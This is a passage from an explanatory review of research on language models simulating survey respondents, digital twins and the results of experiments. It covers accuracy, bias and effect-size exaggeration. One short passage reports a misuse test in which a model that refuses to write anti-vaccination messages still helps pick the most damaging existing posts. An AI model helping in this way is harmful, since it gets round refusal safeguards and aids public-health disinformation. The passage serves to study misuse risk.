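Most of the six models were small or cheap, and the two commercial ones ran on the lowest reasoning setting their makers allow. Some stronger set-ups, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, came close to the random draws or beat them, but none matched the copula. Newer models may do better, but if they don't, common checks might not reveal it, because the random draws did about as well on one overall correlation score as one half of the human sample did when compared with the other half.

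*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) found a similar problem when GPT-5.4 simulated 2,012 World Values Survey respondents in Singapore. The model simulated each respondent 30 times with each of two prompting methods, answering questions about the effects of immigration and whether various kinds of conduct are ever justifiable. The simulated averages were moderately accurate, but the answers varied too little.

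To study how opinions fit together, Lam and colleagues made one map of the human answers and others of the simulated answers, placing two answers close together if the same respondents tended to choose both. They shifted, turned and resized the maps to fit as closely as possible, but the maps still bore little resemblance to each other. A sociologist who used the simulated data to study whether Singaporeans who accept divorce also welcome immigrants, for example, could easily get a wrong answer, even though the average for each question looked reasonable.

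The usual method has a model answer a few questions per prompt. Lam and colleagues also tried asking for all of a person's answers in a single prompt, which cost half as much, took about a seventh of the time and was at least as accurate. The single prompt had largely the same weaknesses, so the mismatch doesn't seem to come simply from splitting the questionnaire across prompts.

Most silicon samples simulate Americans, and accuracy in one country may not carry over to another. Accuracy also varies within countries. Tan and colleagues, cited by Lam and colleagues, found that simulations of Singaporeans were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44.

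### Elections

A forecast made before an election avoids training leakage, and the votes provide a better benchmark than another poll. The 2026 US midterms were also a practical test, because synthetic surveys were circulating alongside ordinary polls. Bessette Pitney Text's *Why Polling Is Difficult This year* (2026) quotes an article in which Pew's president, Michael Dimock, warned before the vote that synthetic surveys "are not reliable substitutes for public opinion".

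Verasight forecast 14 competitive Senate races five weeks before election day. It drew 1,000 personas per state from a detailed breakdown of the electorate, which it had adjusted to fit the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, then gave the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate. Verasight compared the forecasts with preliminary returns and with polling averages from the day it made them:

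| | Synthetic forecasts | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error in the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared miss, so large misses count for more. Its square equals the square of the average lean plus the variance of the misses around that lean. For the synthetic forecasts, 8.3² − 5.7² is about 36, so removing the lean leaves an error of 6.0 points, compared with 5.1 points for the polls. Most of the polls' advantage therefore came from a smaller lean, and the two methods were closer in how accurately they predicted differences between states.

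The result favours real polls but isn't decisive. The difference in winners is one race, and a national swing that the forecasts missed would affect all 14 races. Verasight also sells surveys of its own panel of people, so it has a commercial interest in synthetic polls doing badly. However, it published its method, used a recent model, and considers elections close to a best case for synthetic samples.

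The synthetic forecasts also relied on human data. The 2024 results and Pew's interviews already contain a lot of information about how a state will vote. To know how much GPT-6 Sol added, we would need to compare the forecasts' error with that of a simple forecast made from the same data without a language model.

Verasight also compared its personas with the CNN Voter Poll. The simulated differences between groups mostly ran in the right direction, with a correlation of 0.79, but were too small. The errors were largest for young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024. These voters have weaker ties to a party, so a model that relies on party has less information for predicting their answers. They are also often the voters campaigns care about most.

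In *Polling Without People*, an academic team (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026) simulated the House elections in more psychological detail. They gave their personas biographies and memories of major events, showed some personas news, and took them through a series of steps based on research into how people answer surveys. The resulting estimates were more Democratic than those from personas with only demographic details. That was the right direction according to the polls, but the shift was too large, giving the Democrats a lead of 18.7 points when the polling average was 8.7.

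In Verasight's Senate races, the polls leaned towards the Republicans compared with the actual votes. If the House polls did too, the House simulation overestimated the Democrats by less than 10 points. Even so, it favoured Democrats while Verasight's simulation favoured Republicans, so a campaign can't correct an AI poll by subtracting a standard amount of political bias. It would have to measure the bias of the method and model it uses.

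### Ranking products

The best result for simulated survey samples comes from market research. A 2025 study used 9,300 human responses from 57 Colgate-Palmolive surveys, in which people rated how likely they were to buy personal care products. The simulated consumers reached about 90% of human test-retest reliability when ranking the products.

Test-retest reliability is how closely a survey's results match those of a repeat of it. Two panels of real shoppers won't rank products identically, so it would be unfair to expect a simulation to match one panel perfectly. If the averages from two human panels had a correlation of 0.8, a simulation at 90% of that level would have a correlation of 0.72 with the human results. The 90% doesn't mean that 90% of the simulated shoppers gave the right answer.

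A correlation also doesn't measure whether the ratings are too high or too low overall, or whether the gaps between them are the right size. Suppose real shoppers give three toothpastes average scores of 3.0, 3.4 and 3.8 out of 5, and simulated shoppers give them 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2. The correlation is perfect, although every simulated score is too high and the gap between the best and worst product has shrunk from 0.8 to 0.2. *Synthetic respondents*, an online overview of the research, rates the Colgate-Palmolive result as mixed because the simulated answers were too narrowly spread to measure purchase intent in absolute terms. It also lists a study by Kaiser and colleagues in which models roughly reproduced consumers' overall rankings but gave answers that were too positive and varied too little.

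The 90% figure is also about what people said they would buy, which can differ from what they later bought. Success with toothpaste may not carry over to politics. Porter points out that feelings about a household product may hardly change in six months, while political opinion can change much faster.

A ranking is still useful for exploratory work, such as choosing which five of 57 product ideas to test on real shoppers. But even a correct ranking isn't enough for a company to decide how much of a product to manufacture, because that depends on how many people will buy it.

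## Can a model stand in for a particular person?

A silicon sample can give the council the right percentage while being wrong about individual residents, if the errors cancel out. A digital twin must meet a stricter standard, because it is supposed to give the same answers as one real person. Researchers can test this by asking the person the same questions.

### Building a twin

A twin's prompt contains a record of one person, followed by a new question. The record is usually an interview transcript, answers to earlier surveys, or both. Every twin usually runs on the same model, and only the record changes. For a fair test, the record must not contain the person's answer to the new question.

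The record sometimes contains the answer, but more often the model has to infer it. For example, if someone mentions being a full-time student, the model can guess that they have no supervisor at work.

When a person's record is long, researchers have to choose what to include in the prompt. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, compared prompts containing only 34 background facts, such as age and income, with prompts that added a written summary of the person's past answers. Two further versions also included the past answers most similar to the new question, by wording or by meaning, and these generally did best.

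### A thousand Americans

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built the best-known twins, described in *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*. Some of these researchers had also built the simulated town of 2023. They recruited 1,052 US adults, each of whom talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours. The interviewer followed a script from an unrelated project, with topics ranging from childhood to views on race, and added its own follow-up questions. Participants said about 6,500 words on average.

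Participants then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes, and a personality questionnaire. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. GPT-4o used each participant's interview transcript to predict their answers. For comparison, it also made predictions from age, gender, race and political ideology alone.

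The headline result was that the interview twins reproduced people's GSS answers 85% as accurately as people reproduced their own. This measure is called normalised accuracy:

normalised accuracy = (share of answers the twin gets right) ÷ (share of answers the person repeats two weeks later)

Suppose Maria answers 100 questions and gives the same answer to 80 of them two weeks later. Her digital twin gets 68 right. Its normalised accuracy is 68 ÷ 80 = 85%, although it was wrong about 32 answers. Dividing by 80 adjusts for the fact that Maria's answers depend partly on mood or chance, which no twin could predict.

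The result therefore depends on Maria's consistency as well as on the twin. If she had repeated only 70 answers, the same 68 correct predictions would have given a score of 97%. The score can also exceed 100%. Someone who randomly answers yes to a question 70% of the time will give the same answer twice in only 58% of cases (0.7² + 0.3²). A program that always guesses yes will be right 70% of the time, so its normalised accuracy will be 121% (70 ÷ 58).

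A bigger problem is that the measure doesn't show how much the twin's success depends on information about Maria. If 90% of people answer yes to a question, a program with no information about her will probably get her answer right too.

### What changed in 2026

In a later version of the study, which left out 27 GSS questions that overlapped with interview questions, the interview twins scored 83% and the demographic twins 74%. In November 2026 Park and colleagues published a larger revision that replaced GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5 and added a comparison with simpler methods. One of these predicts that every participant will give the most common answer to each question. Another uses decision trees, a standard statistical technique that learns from people's answers. The last column below, calculated from the published accuracies, shows how much of the distance each method covers between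 the accuracy of the most common answer (0%) and people's own consistency (100%).

| Method | GSS answers correct | Normalised accuracy | Share of distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Twin from demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Twin from interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Twin from interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Decision trees | 72.6% | 91% | 66% |
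| Participants two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The demographic twins reached a normalised accuracy of 76%, hardly better than giving everyone the same answer. The twins built from interviews and surveys did much better. They matched the decision trees, which, unlike the twins, had to learn from people's answers.

The interviews seem to contain more detail than the twins need. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. They estimate that the interview contains the answer to about one in ten GSS questions and a basis for inferring the answer to about another four in ten.

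Richer records did not improve predictions in the economic games, which involve choices such as how much money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' predictions were off by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, about the same as predicting the average choice (0.28). When participants repeated the games, their own choices differed by 0.21. What people say about themselves in an interview may not show how they act when generosity costs them money.

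In the five experiments, the twins built from interviews and surveys typically overstated effect sizes by a factor of 4.9, compared with 8.2 for the demographic twins. They ranked the five effects well, with a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real effect sizes, but five experiments is a small sample.

Three members of the team have since co-founded Simile, the start-up that sells simulated customers, and a fourth holds equity in it. The team collected the data and ran the first analyses before the company existed, but made the revisions after it was founded.

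### Two thousand more twins, and new questions

Other researchers can't freely download Park and colleagues' interviews, because the transcripts are too personal. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) produced a public alternative, *Twin-2K-500*. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences, in sessions totaling about two and a half hours per person. Some questions came from classic experiments on errors of judgment, such as letting money already spent affect the next decision. The researchers kept the answers to these experiments and to a set of shopping questions out of the digital twins' profiles, and repeated those questions in the final session.

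Many of these questions use scales, so Toubia and colleagues gave credit for near misses:

accuracy = 1 − (distance between prediction and answer) ÷ (range of the scale)

If Maria chooses 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her simulated twin chooses 6, they differ by 1 out of a possible 6 points, so the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 83%. The twins' accuracy was about 72%, while people matched their own earlier answers with an accuracy of 81.7%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the twins a normalised accuracy of 88%. However, the twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in people, and many of the experiments are famous enough for the training data to contain their results.

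Four of the six researchers then joined a larger team for a tougher test. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 new studies with people from the same panel, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, misinformation and luxury goods. The team registered the studies and their 164 outcomes in advance, so they could not choose the most striking outcomes afterwards. GPT-4.1 received each person's full record, about 128,000 characters long, and answered the same questions.

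| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Because near misses earn credit, even random answers score 0.629. Twins given the full record were almost no more accurate than the demographic twins. The full record did raise the correlation, which measures whether people with higher answers also have twins with higher answers, but it was still low at 0.197. If answers follow a bell curve, a guess based on these twins about which of two people gave the higher answer would be right about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

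Park and colleagues originally reported much higher correlations, partly because they calculated them across questions for each person. Such a correlation can be high even if a twin's answers reflect only which questions most people agree with. Peng and colleagues calculated theirs across people for each question, which is what a researcher needs to find out who is more likely to buy a product or support a policy.

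They also found five systematic distortions:

- The twins were too alike. Their answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes.
- They relied on stereotypes. Their answers were much closer to those of the demographic twins than to those of the real person.
- They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
- They leaned towards certain opinions. For example, they were more trusting of other people and more accepting of hiring algorithms.
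- They were too rational and well informed. They tended to answer factual questions perfectly and avoided some common errors of judgment.

The test for stereotyping is a little harsh because people aren't perfectly consistent. The twins' answers differed from people's by about 25% of the scale and from the demographic twins' by 13%. But in the earlier data, people's repeated answers differed by about 18% of the scale, so even a perfect copy of someone would have missed some of the new answers.

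The fifth distortion had an exception. In a new experiment, the twins did not reproduce people's tendency to stick with a default option, but in a well-known one they reproduced it strongly. This looks like leakage from the training data, and it suggests that tests based on famous experiments overstate how well the twins match people.

### Does a rich profile beat an average?

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, compared language models with a method that ignores the person entirely. It predicts that everyone will give the average answer to the question, calculated from other people's answers. The average won in all four datasets they tried (accuracy out of 100):

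| Data | Language model | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of the 19 new studies (GPT-4.1) | 75.8 | 76.9 |
| Held-out questions from the 2,058 people (GPT-4.1-mini) | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| US election survey (GPT-3) | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| 40 social science studies (fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B) | 71.4 | 73.3 |

In the second dataset, the average answer had a normalised accuracy of 92.6%, compared with 89.0% for the twins. A company could advertise 92.6% accuracy without any information about individual customers.

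Ahn and colleagues then asked whether the twins were missing something predictable or just noise. They split each answer into four parts:

answer = average for the question + person's general tendency + person's particular view of this question + noise

Maria might give higher ratings than most people to nearly everything (a general tendency) or only to buses (a particular view). The 2,058 people had answered some questions twice, so the researchers could separate lasting differences from noise. Particular views made up 54.8% of the variation around the average, general tendencies 6.4% and noise 38.8%. The twins recovered only about a tenth of the variation in particular views, while people's earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%, so most of what the twins missed was a lasting part of people's views.

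Part of the problem lies in how models use the profiles. Using the same profiles, ridge regression, a simple statistical method, explained 15.4% of the variation around the average, while the twins explained 5.3%. The regression had an advantage, though, because it could also learn from other participants' answers to each question. The profiles are also limited. When Peng and colleagues trained another statistical method on full profiles and the answers of 650 people, the correlation between its predictions and new people's answers stayed below 0.29.

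Training a model further on human answers doesn't necessarily solve this. In the 19 studies, it made the answers of GPT-4.1's twins vary almost as much as people's, but made the model worse at predicting each person's views.

Unlike a twin, these baselines can be used only if real people have already answered the question. Peng and colleagues found that their statistical method needed answers from about 180 people to match the twins' correlation, and from about 75 to match their accuracy. Those figures are a fair estimate of how many people's answers a twin can substitute for on a new question.

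Twins lose to an average here but beat the most common answer by 13 points on the GSS. The scoring differs, and giving credit for near misses rewards safe answers near the middle. The questions probably matter more. A rich profile helps when it contains something relevant to the question. The GSS asks about attitudes and circumstances, and the best twins had records full of related answers. Ahn and colleagues saw a similar contrast within one dataset, where twins captured far more of people's particular views on ten questions about support for policies than on 29 others.

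### Easy questions and typical people

Jia and colleagues looked more closely at which answers twins get right. They used a Dutch panel that surveys the same people year after year. For each of two tests, they built twins of 500 people from answers given before 2023 and used the twins to predict later answers. The models were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5.

In the test on the panel's regular surveys, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers with no information about the person, and the best twins matched 53.6%. The choice of model made little difference. Accuracy depended most on how much people's answers to a question varied, and twins did best where most people agreed. They also did better for people with common patterns of answers. Family, religion and politics were among the subjects that were easier to predict than personality and leisure.

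When people mostly agree on a question, a twin can be accurate just by giving the average answer, so its accuracy is weak evidence that it captures the individual. Twins are least reliable for unusual people and divisive questions, where knowing the individual would be most useful.

Accuracy was similar across gender, age and type of household. The bias that Peng and colleagues found concerned education, income and political views, so the two findings don't conflict.

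### Groups and individuals

Simulations of groups are more accurate when the model has a detailed profile of each person rather than only demographics. In the 2026 version of Park and colleagues' study, adding interviews and surveys about halved the average error in the mean answer to a question, from 0.31 to 0.16 standard deviations. The spread of answers rose from 70% to 87% of the human spread. Attitudes still correlated more strongly with ideology in these simulations than among the participants (0.38 on average, compared with 0.26), but less strongly than in the simulations based only on demographics (0.57).

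The gain is smaller on less familiar questions. The twins' averages in the 19 studies were off by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues liken to the error from surveying roughly ten people. Pew's profile-based twins also did poorly.

Accurate averages also don't mean that the twins fall into the same groups as real people. Jia and colleagues sorted respondents into clusters by their answers, did the same with the twins, and scored the agreement between the two groupings from 0 (chance) to 1 (identical). In the regular-survey test, 11 of the 12 combinations of model and profile scored 0.011 or less. A company using the twins to identify types of customer would have found types that don't match the real ones. Kumagae and Kaneko found that a statistical model with two types of respondent covered real people better than any of their six language models did, though they had fitted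 the statistical model to those same people.

Building twins of a group also requires interviewing its members. If researchers have only one question, it would be simpler to ask the members directly. The interviews are more worthwhile if researchers will ask the twins many related questions, especially to decide which questions to include in a real survey.

The evidence is weaker for individuals. Suppose the council's twins indicate that Maria supports the driving charge more than her neighbour Tom does. With a correlation of about 0.2, a ranking like this is right about 56% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.3 (56 ÷ 44). Records with many related opinions could make the rankings more accurate, but the council would have to check this for each question by comparing other residents' actual answers with those of their twins.

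## Can simulated participants predict the results of experiments?

The council may also want to know what would change residents' minds about the driving charge. It could run an experiment, showing a message about cleaner air to a random half of a group of residents and nothing to the other half. The difference in support for the charge between the two halves is called the treatment effect.

This makes an experiment a different test from a survey. If b₁ is the error in simulated support among residents who saw the message, and b₀ the error among those who didn't, then:

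simulated effect = real effect + (b₁ − b₀)

Suppose real support is 40% without the message and 43% with it. A simulation that gives 60% and 63% overestimates support by 20 points both times, so the errors cancel out and it gets the three-point effect exactly right. A simulation that gives 40% and 49% estimates support much more accurately but triples the effect. Short messages often change support by only a few points, so even a small difference between b₁ and b₀, the errors with and without the message, can exceed the effect.

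### Seventy survey experiments

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested simulated experiments in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (*Nature*). They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative US samples, with 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects. The original researchers all registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the striking results.

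For each experiment, the team gave GPT-4 (an OpenAI model from 2023) a description of a hypothetical American, the text that participants in one condition had read, and the survey question. GPT-4 then estimated how that person would answer. The team repeated this for a representative range of people in every condition and compared the simulated answers between conditions to get a predicted effect.

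The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, the 2024 preprint by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 on a slightly different archive of 476 effects and 105,165 participants. If effects follow a bell curve, a simulation with that correlation would correctly pick the larger of two effects about 82% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 4.7. For the digital twins in the 19 new studies, the equivalent figure for ranking two people was only 56%.

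Reports of some of the experiments may have been in GPT-4's training data, so the team separately analyzed the studies that had not been published or posted online by its training cutoff. The correlation for these studies remained high (0.90 in the preprint). So GPT-4 can't have relied only on remembered results, although it could still have drawn on older studies of similar questions. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, also produced high correlations.

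GPT-4's forecasts were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. Pooled forecasts are hard to match because averaging many people's guesses cancels out some of their mistakes. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary that combining the human and model forecasts worked better than either alone. This suggests that people and GPT-4 tend to make different mistakes.

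Bickley also says that accuracy was broadly good across demographic groups but somewhat better for white and Republican samples. Pew, however, found its digital twins especially error-prone for Republicans. Pew used different simulations, but both findings could hold even for a single model. If the model misjudged Republicans' opinions by the same amount in every condition, the error would bias a poll but cancel out when an experiment compared the conditions.

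The correlations were lower in a second archive, which covered 606 effects from 15 megastudies. A megastudy tests many interventions at once, such as a dozen ways of encouraging people to get vaccinated. The correlations were probably lower partly because the interventions in a megastudy resemble each other more than treatments from unrelated experiments do. Ranking twelve reminders is harder than predicting that a vivid story will outperform a one-line reminder. Pooled expert forecasts did about as well as the model here too, so the task may just be hard.

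### The right order and the wrong size

GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects, by a factor of about two according to Bickley. As with the toothpaste ratings, a high correlation doesn't rule out errors of scale. Suppose the council has four messages about the driving charge:

| Message | Real rise in support | Simulated rise |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of parking | 1 point | 3 points |
| Road safety | 2 points | 3 points |
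| Cleaner air | 4 points | 8 points |
| Faster buses | 5 points | 10 points |
| Average | 3 points | 6 points |

The correlation is 0.97, and the simulation correctly identifies the best message. But if a campaign is worth its cost only when it raises support by at least six points, a council that relied on the simulation would pay for one that isn't worth running.

Halving the simulated figures would bring them close to the real ones here, but the council can't assume that halving will always work. When Park and colleagues simulated five experiments with digital twins built from interviews and surveys, the simulated figures were typically 4.9 times the real ones. The council would need human data to find the right correction for a new experiment.

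Ashokkumar and colleagues asked 460 social scientists how they would probably use such predictions and what risks they saw. Ashokkumar's team then used its archives to assess several applications, including pilot testing, choosing which interventions to try, and identifying published effects that need replication.

A twofold exaggeration of effect sizes does little harm when choosing between interventions, because that depends mainly on ranking them correctly, but it can ruin the planning of a study. The number of participants needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who believes an effect is twice its real size will recruit a quarter of the people needed. With that sample, a study meant to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect would have a chance of about 29%.

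The team also tested whether someone could misuse GPT-4 to identify the social media posts most likely to reduce people's intention to get vaccinated against COVID. As Bickley points out, a model that refuses to write anti-vaccination messages could still help someone choose the most damaging ones from an existing set, so safeguards that only block harmful writing would not prevent this.

### What does a significant simulated effect tell us?

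*A Large-Scale Replication of Scenario-Based Experiments in Psychology and Management* (Cui et al., 2025) compares simulated and human participants in experiments where participants read about a situation, such as a manager criticising an employee, and say how they would react. It checks whether both groups lead to the same conclusion about whether an effect is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large.

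Cui and colleagues repeated 156 experiments with language models. According to *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026), the simulations reproduced between 73% and 81% of the main effects and between 46% and 63% of the interactions. An interaction is an effect that depends on another factor, such as a message that persuades cyclists more than drivers. Measuring one means comparing two differences, so errors have more chances to distort the result. The success rate also dropped sharply on socially sensitive topics.

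Even with a replication rate of 81%, a significant result in a simulation is strong evidence of an effect only if simulations rarely find a significant effect when the human experiment found none. Hullman and colleagues cite a rate of up to 83% for these false positives, depending on the model. If one model had both rates, the likelihood ratio would be 0.81 ÷ 0.83 = 0.98, so a significant result would be almost no evidence that an effect exists.

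Those are the highest figures on each side, however, and they may belong to different models. The ratio has to use two rates for the same one. An earlier version of the study, *Can AI replace human subjects?*, gives both for GPT-4, from 154 experiments with 618 main effects. GPT-4 reproduced 76.0% of the main effects and found significant effects in 71.6% of the cases where people had shown none:

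likelihood ratio = 0.760 ÷ 0.716 = 1.06

If the council had thought there was a 30% chance that its message worked, a significant simulated effect should raise that to about 31%. A nonsignificant result should also change the estimate very little, since such results were nearly as common for real effects as for null ones.

Some of the human null results may be real effects that the original experiments were too small to detect, and GPT-4 would have been right to find those. Suppose that half of the nulls were missed effects and that GPT-4 detected 76% of them, as it did with the known effects. It must then have found effects in about 67% of the true nulls to reach 71.6% overall, and the ratio of its detection rate for real effects to its rate for true nulls rises only to 1.13.

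The direction of the result adds some information. GPT-4's 76.0% includes only significant effects in the same direction as in people, while false alarms can be in either direction. If the false alarms split evenly between the two directions, a significant effect in the direction the council expected would have a ratio of about 2.1. If they were all in the expected direction, the ratio would stay at 1.06.

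Simulations are better at predicting the direction of a real effect. Suppose the council already knows that a message has some effect but not whether it helps or backfires. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of real effects, so it reversed at most 24% of them. The ratio in favour of the simulated direction is therefore at least 0.76 ÷ 0.24, or about 3. This makes the result easier to reconcile with the high correlation that Ashokkumar and colleagues found, since simulated effects can be in roughly the right order even when nearly all of them are statistically significant.

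One probable cause of so many false alarms is that simulated answers vary too little. Suppose an experiment with 100 people in each condition finds a difference of 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, and the answers have a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard error of the difference is 1.5 × √(2/100) = 0.21, so the difference is far from significant. If simulated answers show the same difference but have a standard deviation of only 0.5, the standard error is 0.07, and the difference is now 2.8 standard errors and clearly significant. The effect size in standard deviations also triples, from 0.13 to 0.40.

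GPT-4 reproduced effect sizes poorly. Only 19.44% of its confidence intervals, the ranges meant to show where the true effect probably lies, contained the effect from the original experiment. Most of its effects were larger than the upper end of the human confidence interval.

A study that reports only successful replications can't reveal this problem. NormCoRe also describes a simulation of 133 findings from 45 articles in the *Journal of Marketing*, which reproduced 76% of main effects and 68% of interactions. Those rates may be impressive, or the personas may respond to almost any manipulation. To tell which, we would need to know how often the same method finds effects that real consumers don't show.

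### Forecasts without simulated participants

Researchers can also ask a model to predict an experiment's effect directly, without simulating participants. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues tested this in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (2024), using a large experiment about emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts. The correlation for the older GPT-3.5 was only 0.07.

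Direct forecasts have also been fairly accurate for field experiments, which take place in ordinary settings such as schools and workplaces. *The AI interviewer* cites work by Chen and colleagues in which language models predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments with about 78% accuracy. *Simulating Public Opinion* notes that accuracy was lower for studies of gender or of non-Western settings. The overall figure is hard to judge without knowing how often someone would be right by always predicting that the intervention works.

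*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) provides a stronger test, comparing models' forecasts with simple alternatives. Vivalt had models forecast effects from the plans economists had registered for their studies, most of them randomised trials, without searching the web. To limit the chance that a model had seen the results in training, she used only papers whose results first became public in 2026, after the forecasting model's training cutoff. The main sample has 1,459 effects from 36 papers.

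GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in the comparison, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. Using the average effect from the other papers as the forecast gave a median error of 0.082.

Mean squared error, which gives large misses more weight, allows a comparison with running a small experiment. The real results contain random error of their own, so Vivalt subtracted an estimate of it where the papers allowed. In a simple experiment with n people in each of two groups, the expected squared error from chance is about 2/n, measured in squared standard deviations. Setting 2/n equal to each method's error gives a rough equivalent:

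| Method | Adjusted mean squared error | Equivalent experiment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0145 | 138 people per group |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0323 | 62 people per group |
| Always predict no effect | 0.0383 | 52 people per group |

By this measure, always predicting no effect is as accurate as an experiment on 104 people, because most of the real effects are small. GPT-6 Astra's forecasts are as accurate as a considerably larger experiment, although a few papers with very large errors strongly influence these figures.

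The forecasts were also close to the right size. When Vivalt fitted a line relating real effects to forecasts, the slope for GPT-6 Astra was 0.86, so forecasts that differed by 0.10 standard deviations went with real effects that differed by about 0.086. Forecasts twice the size of the real effects would give a slope of about 0.5. The models also gave ranges meant to contain 80% of the results. These ranges contained roughly that share, and the effects with wider ranges were harder to predict.

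Newer models alone may not explain this, since Park and colleagues' twins ran on Claude Opus 5.5, also a 2026 model, and still overstated effects almost fivefold. Asking for the effect directly may have helped. Jang and colleagues found something similar with surveys, where GPT-4o came closer to real opinion when they asked it for the percentages than when they added up its personas' answers. The experiments differ too much to settle the matter, and none of these studies compared both methods on the same recent results.

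If direct forecasts are better, simulated participants could still be useful, for example by revealing that a question is confusing or suggesting reasons for an answer that a researcher hadn't considered. But a council that only wants to know which of its messages will work best should probably ask for a forecast first. It should also supply plenty of detail, since Vivalt found that longer study plans were associated with more accurate forecasts.

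### Models trained on human behavior

General-purpose chatbots learn about people mostly from text written for other purposes. Some researchers instead fine-tune a model on the choices people made in experiments, which means training it further on this narrower set of data.

The best-known example is Centaur, which Binz and colleagues made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on data from 160 psychology experiments. They call it a "foundation model of human cognition". They scored it by log loss, the same penalty developers use in pre-training.

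Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways that Binz and colleagues tested Centaur. In one, the model predicted the behavior of new participants in experiments it had already learned from. In the other, it predicted behavior in experiments it hadn't seen. The second test is much closer to what researchers need, because they have less need to simulate an experiment if they already have data from it. Hullman and colleagues class both as heuristic validation, in which good results on some studies make researchers more confident about others but don't guarantee anything about them.

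Centaur's accuracy also varies greatly between tasks. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis et al., 2025) reports that it captures just under 10% of the variation in human data on some tasks and over 90% on others. Someone with a new task would need to know how accurate Centaur is on that task before relying on it.

The name is also open to the objection that a model can predict choices without making them as people do, just as Lin's digital clock tells the time without gears. Binz and colleagues hope to turn Centaur into a unified theory of cognition, and they found that fine-tuning brought the model's internal activity closer to human brain scans. That is some evidence of a shared process, but two systems that handle the same words and choices could also show similar patterns for other reasons.

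In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, on their dataset SocSci210, which contains 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. They tested the fine-tuned model on studies left out of training. Its predicted distributions of answers were 26% closer to the human ones than the original model's, and 13% closer than GPT-4o's. Another version of the paper gives the first figure as 36%.

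The gain was much larger, at 71%, when the model had trained on some conditions of a study and had to predict the others. The council could test a few messages on residents, train a model on their answers and use it to predict the effects of the rest. Fine-tuning also reduced a measure of bias between demographic groups by 10.6%.

But a fine-tuned model can match the distribution of people's answers more closely and still be worse at predicting an experiment's effect. Suppose people's average answer is 4.0 in one condition and 4.3 in the other. The original model gives 5.0 and 5.3, and the fine-tuned one gives 4.1 and 4.1. The fine-tuned model's averages are much closer to the human ones, but it misses the 0.3 difference between conditions, which the original model got right. To know whether a fine-tuned model is better at predicting experiments, researchers have to score the differences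 between conditions as well as the answers within each one.

Training a model on experiments also makes them less useful for testing it. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) trains its model on 63 studies from Cui and colleagues' collection. The collection contains summary statistics rather than individual responses, so the training relied on artificial respondents created for the purpose. Testing the model on those 63 studies would partly measure memorization.

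### Repeating whole studies

Two projects from 2026 test whether researchers would draw the same conclusions from simulated participants as from real ones. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) replaced human participants with models and kept the experimental design and statistical analysis the same. Some models reproduced the direction of the effects and the interactions between them, while others exaggerated or distorted the effect sizes. The paper concludes that simulated participants can show whether an effect exists and its direction, but not necessarily its size.

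The claim that simulations can predict the direction of an effect fits the other evidence well. The claim that they can predict whether an effect exists is more doubtful, because GPT-4 had a false alarm rate of 71.6%, and success on an experiment that did find an effect can't establish that claim.

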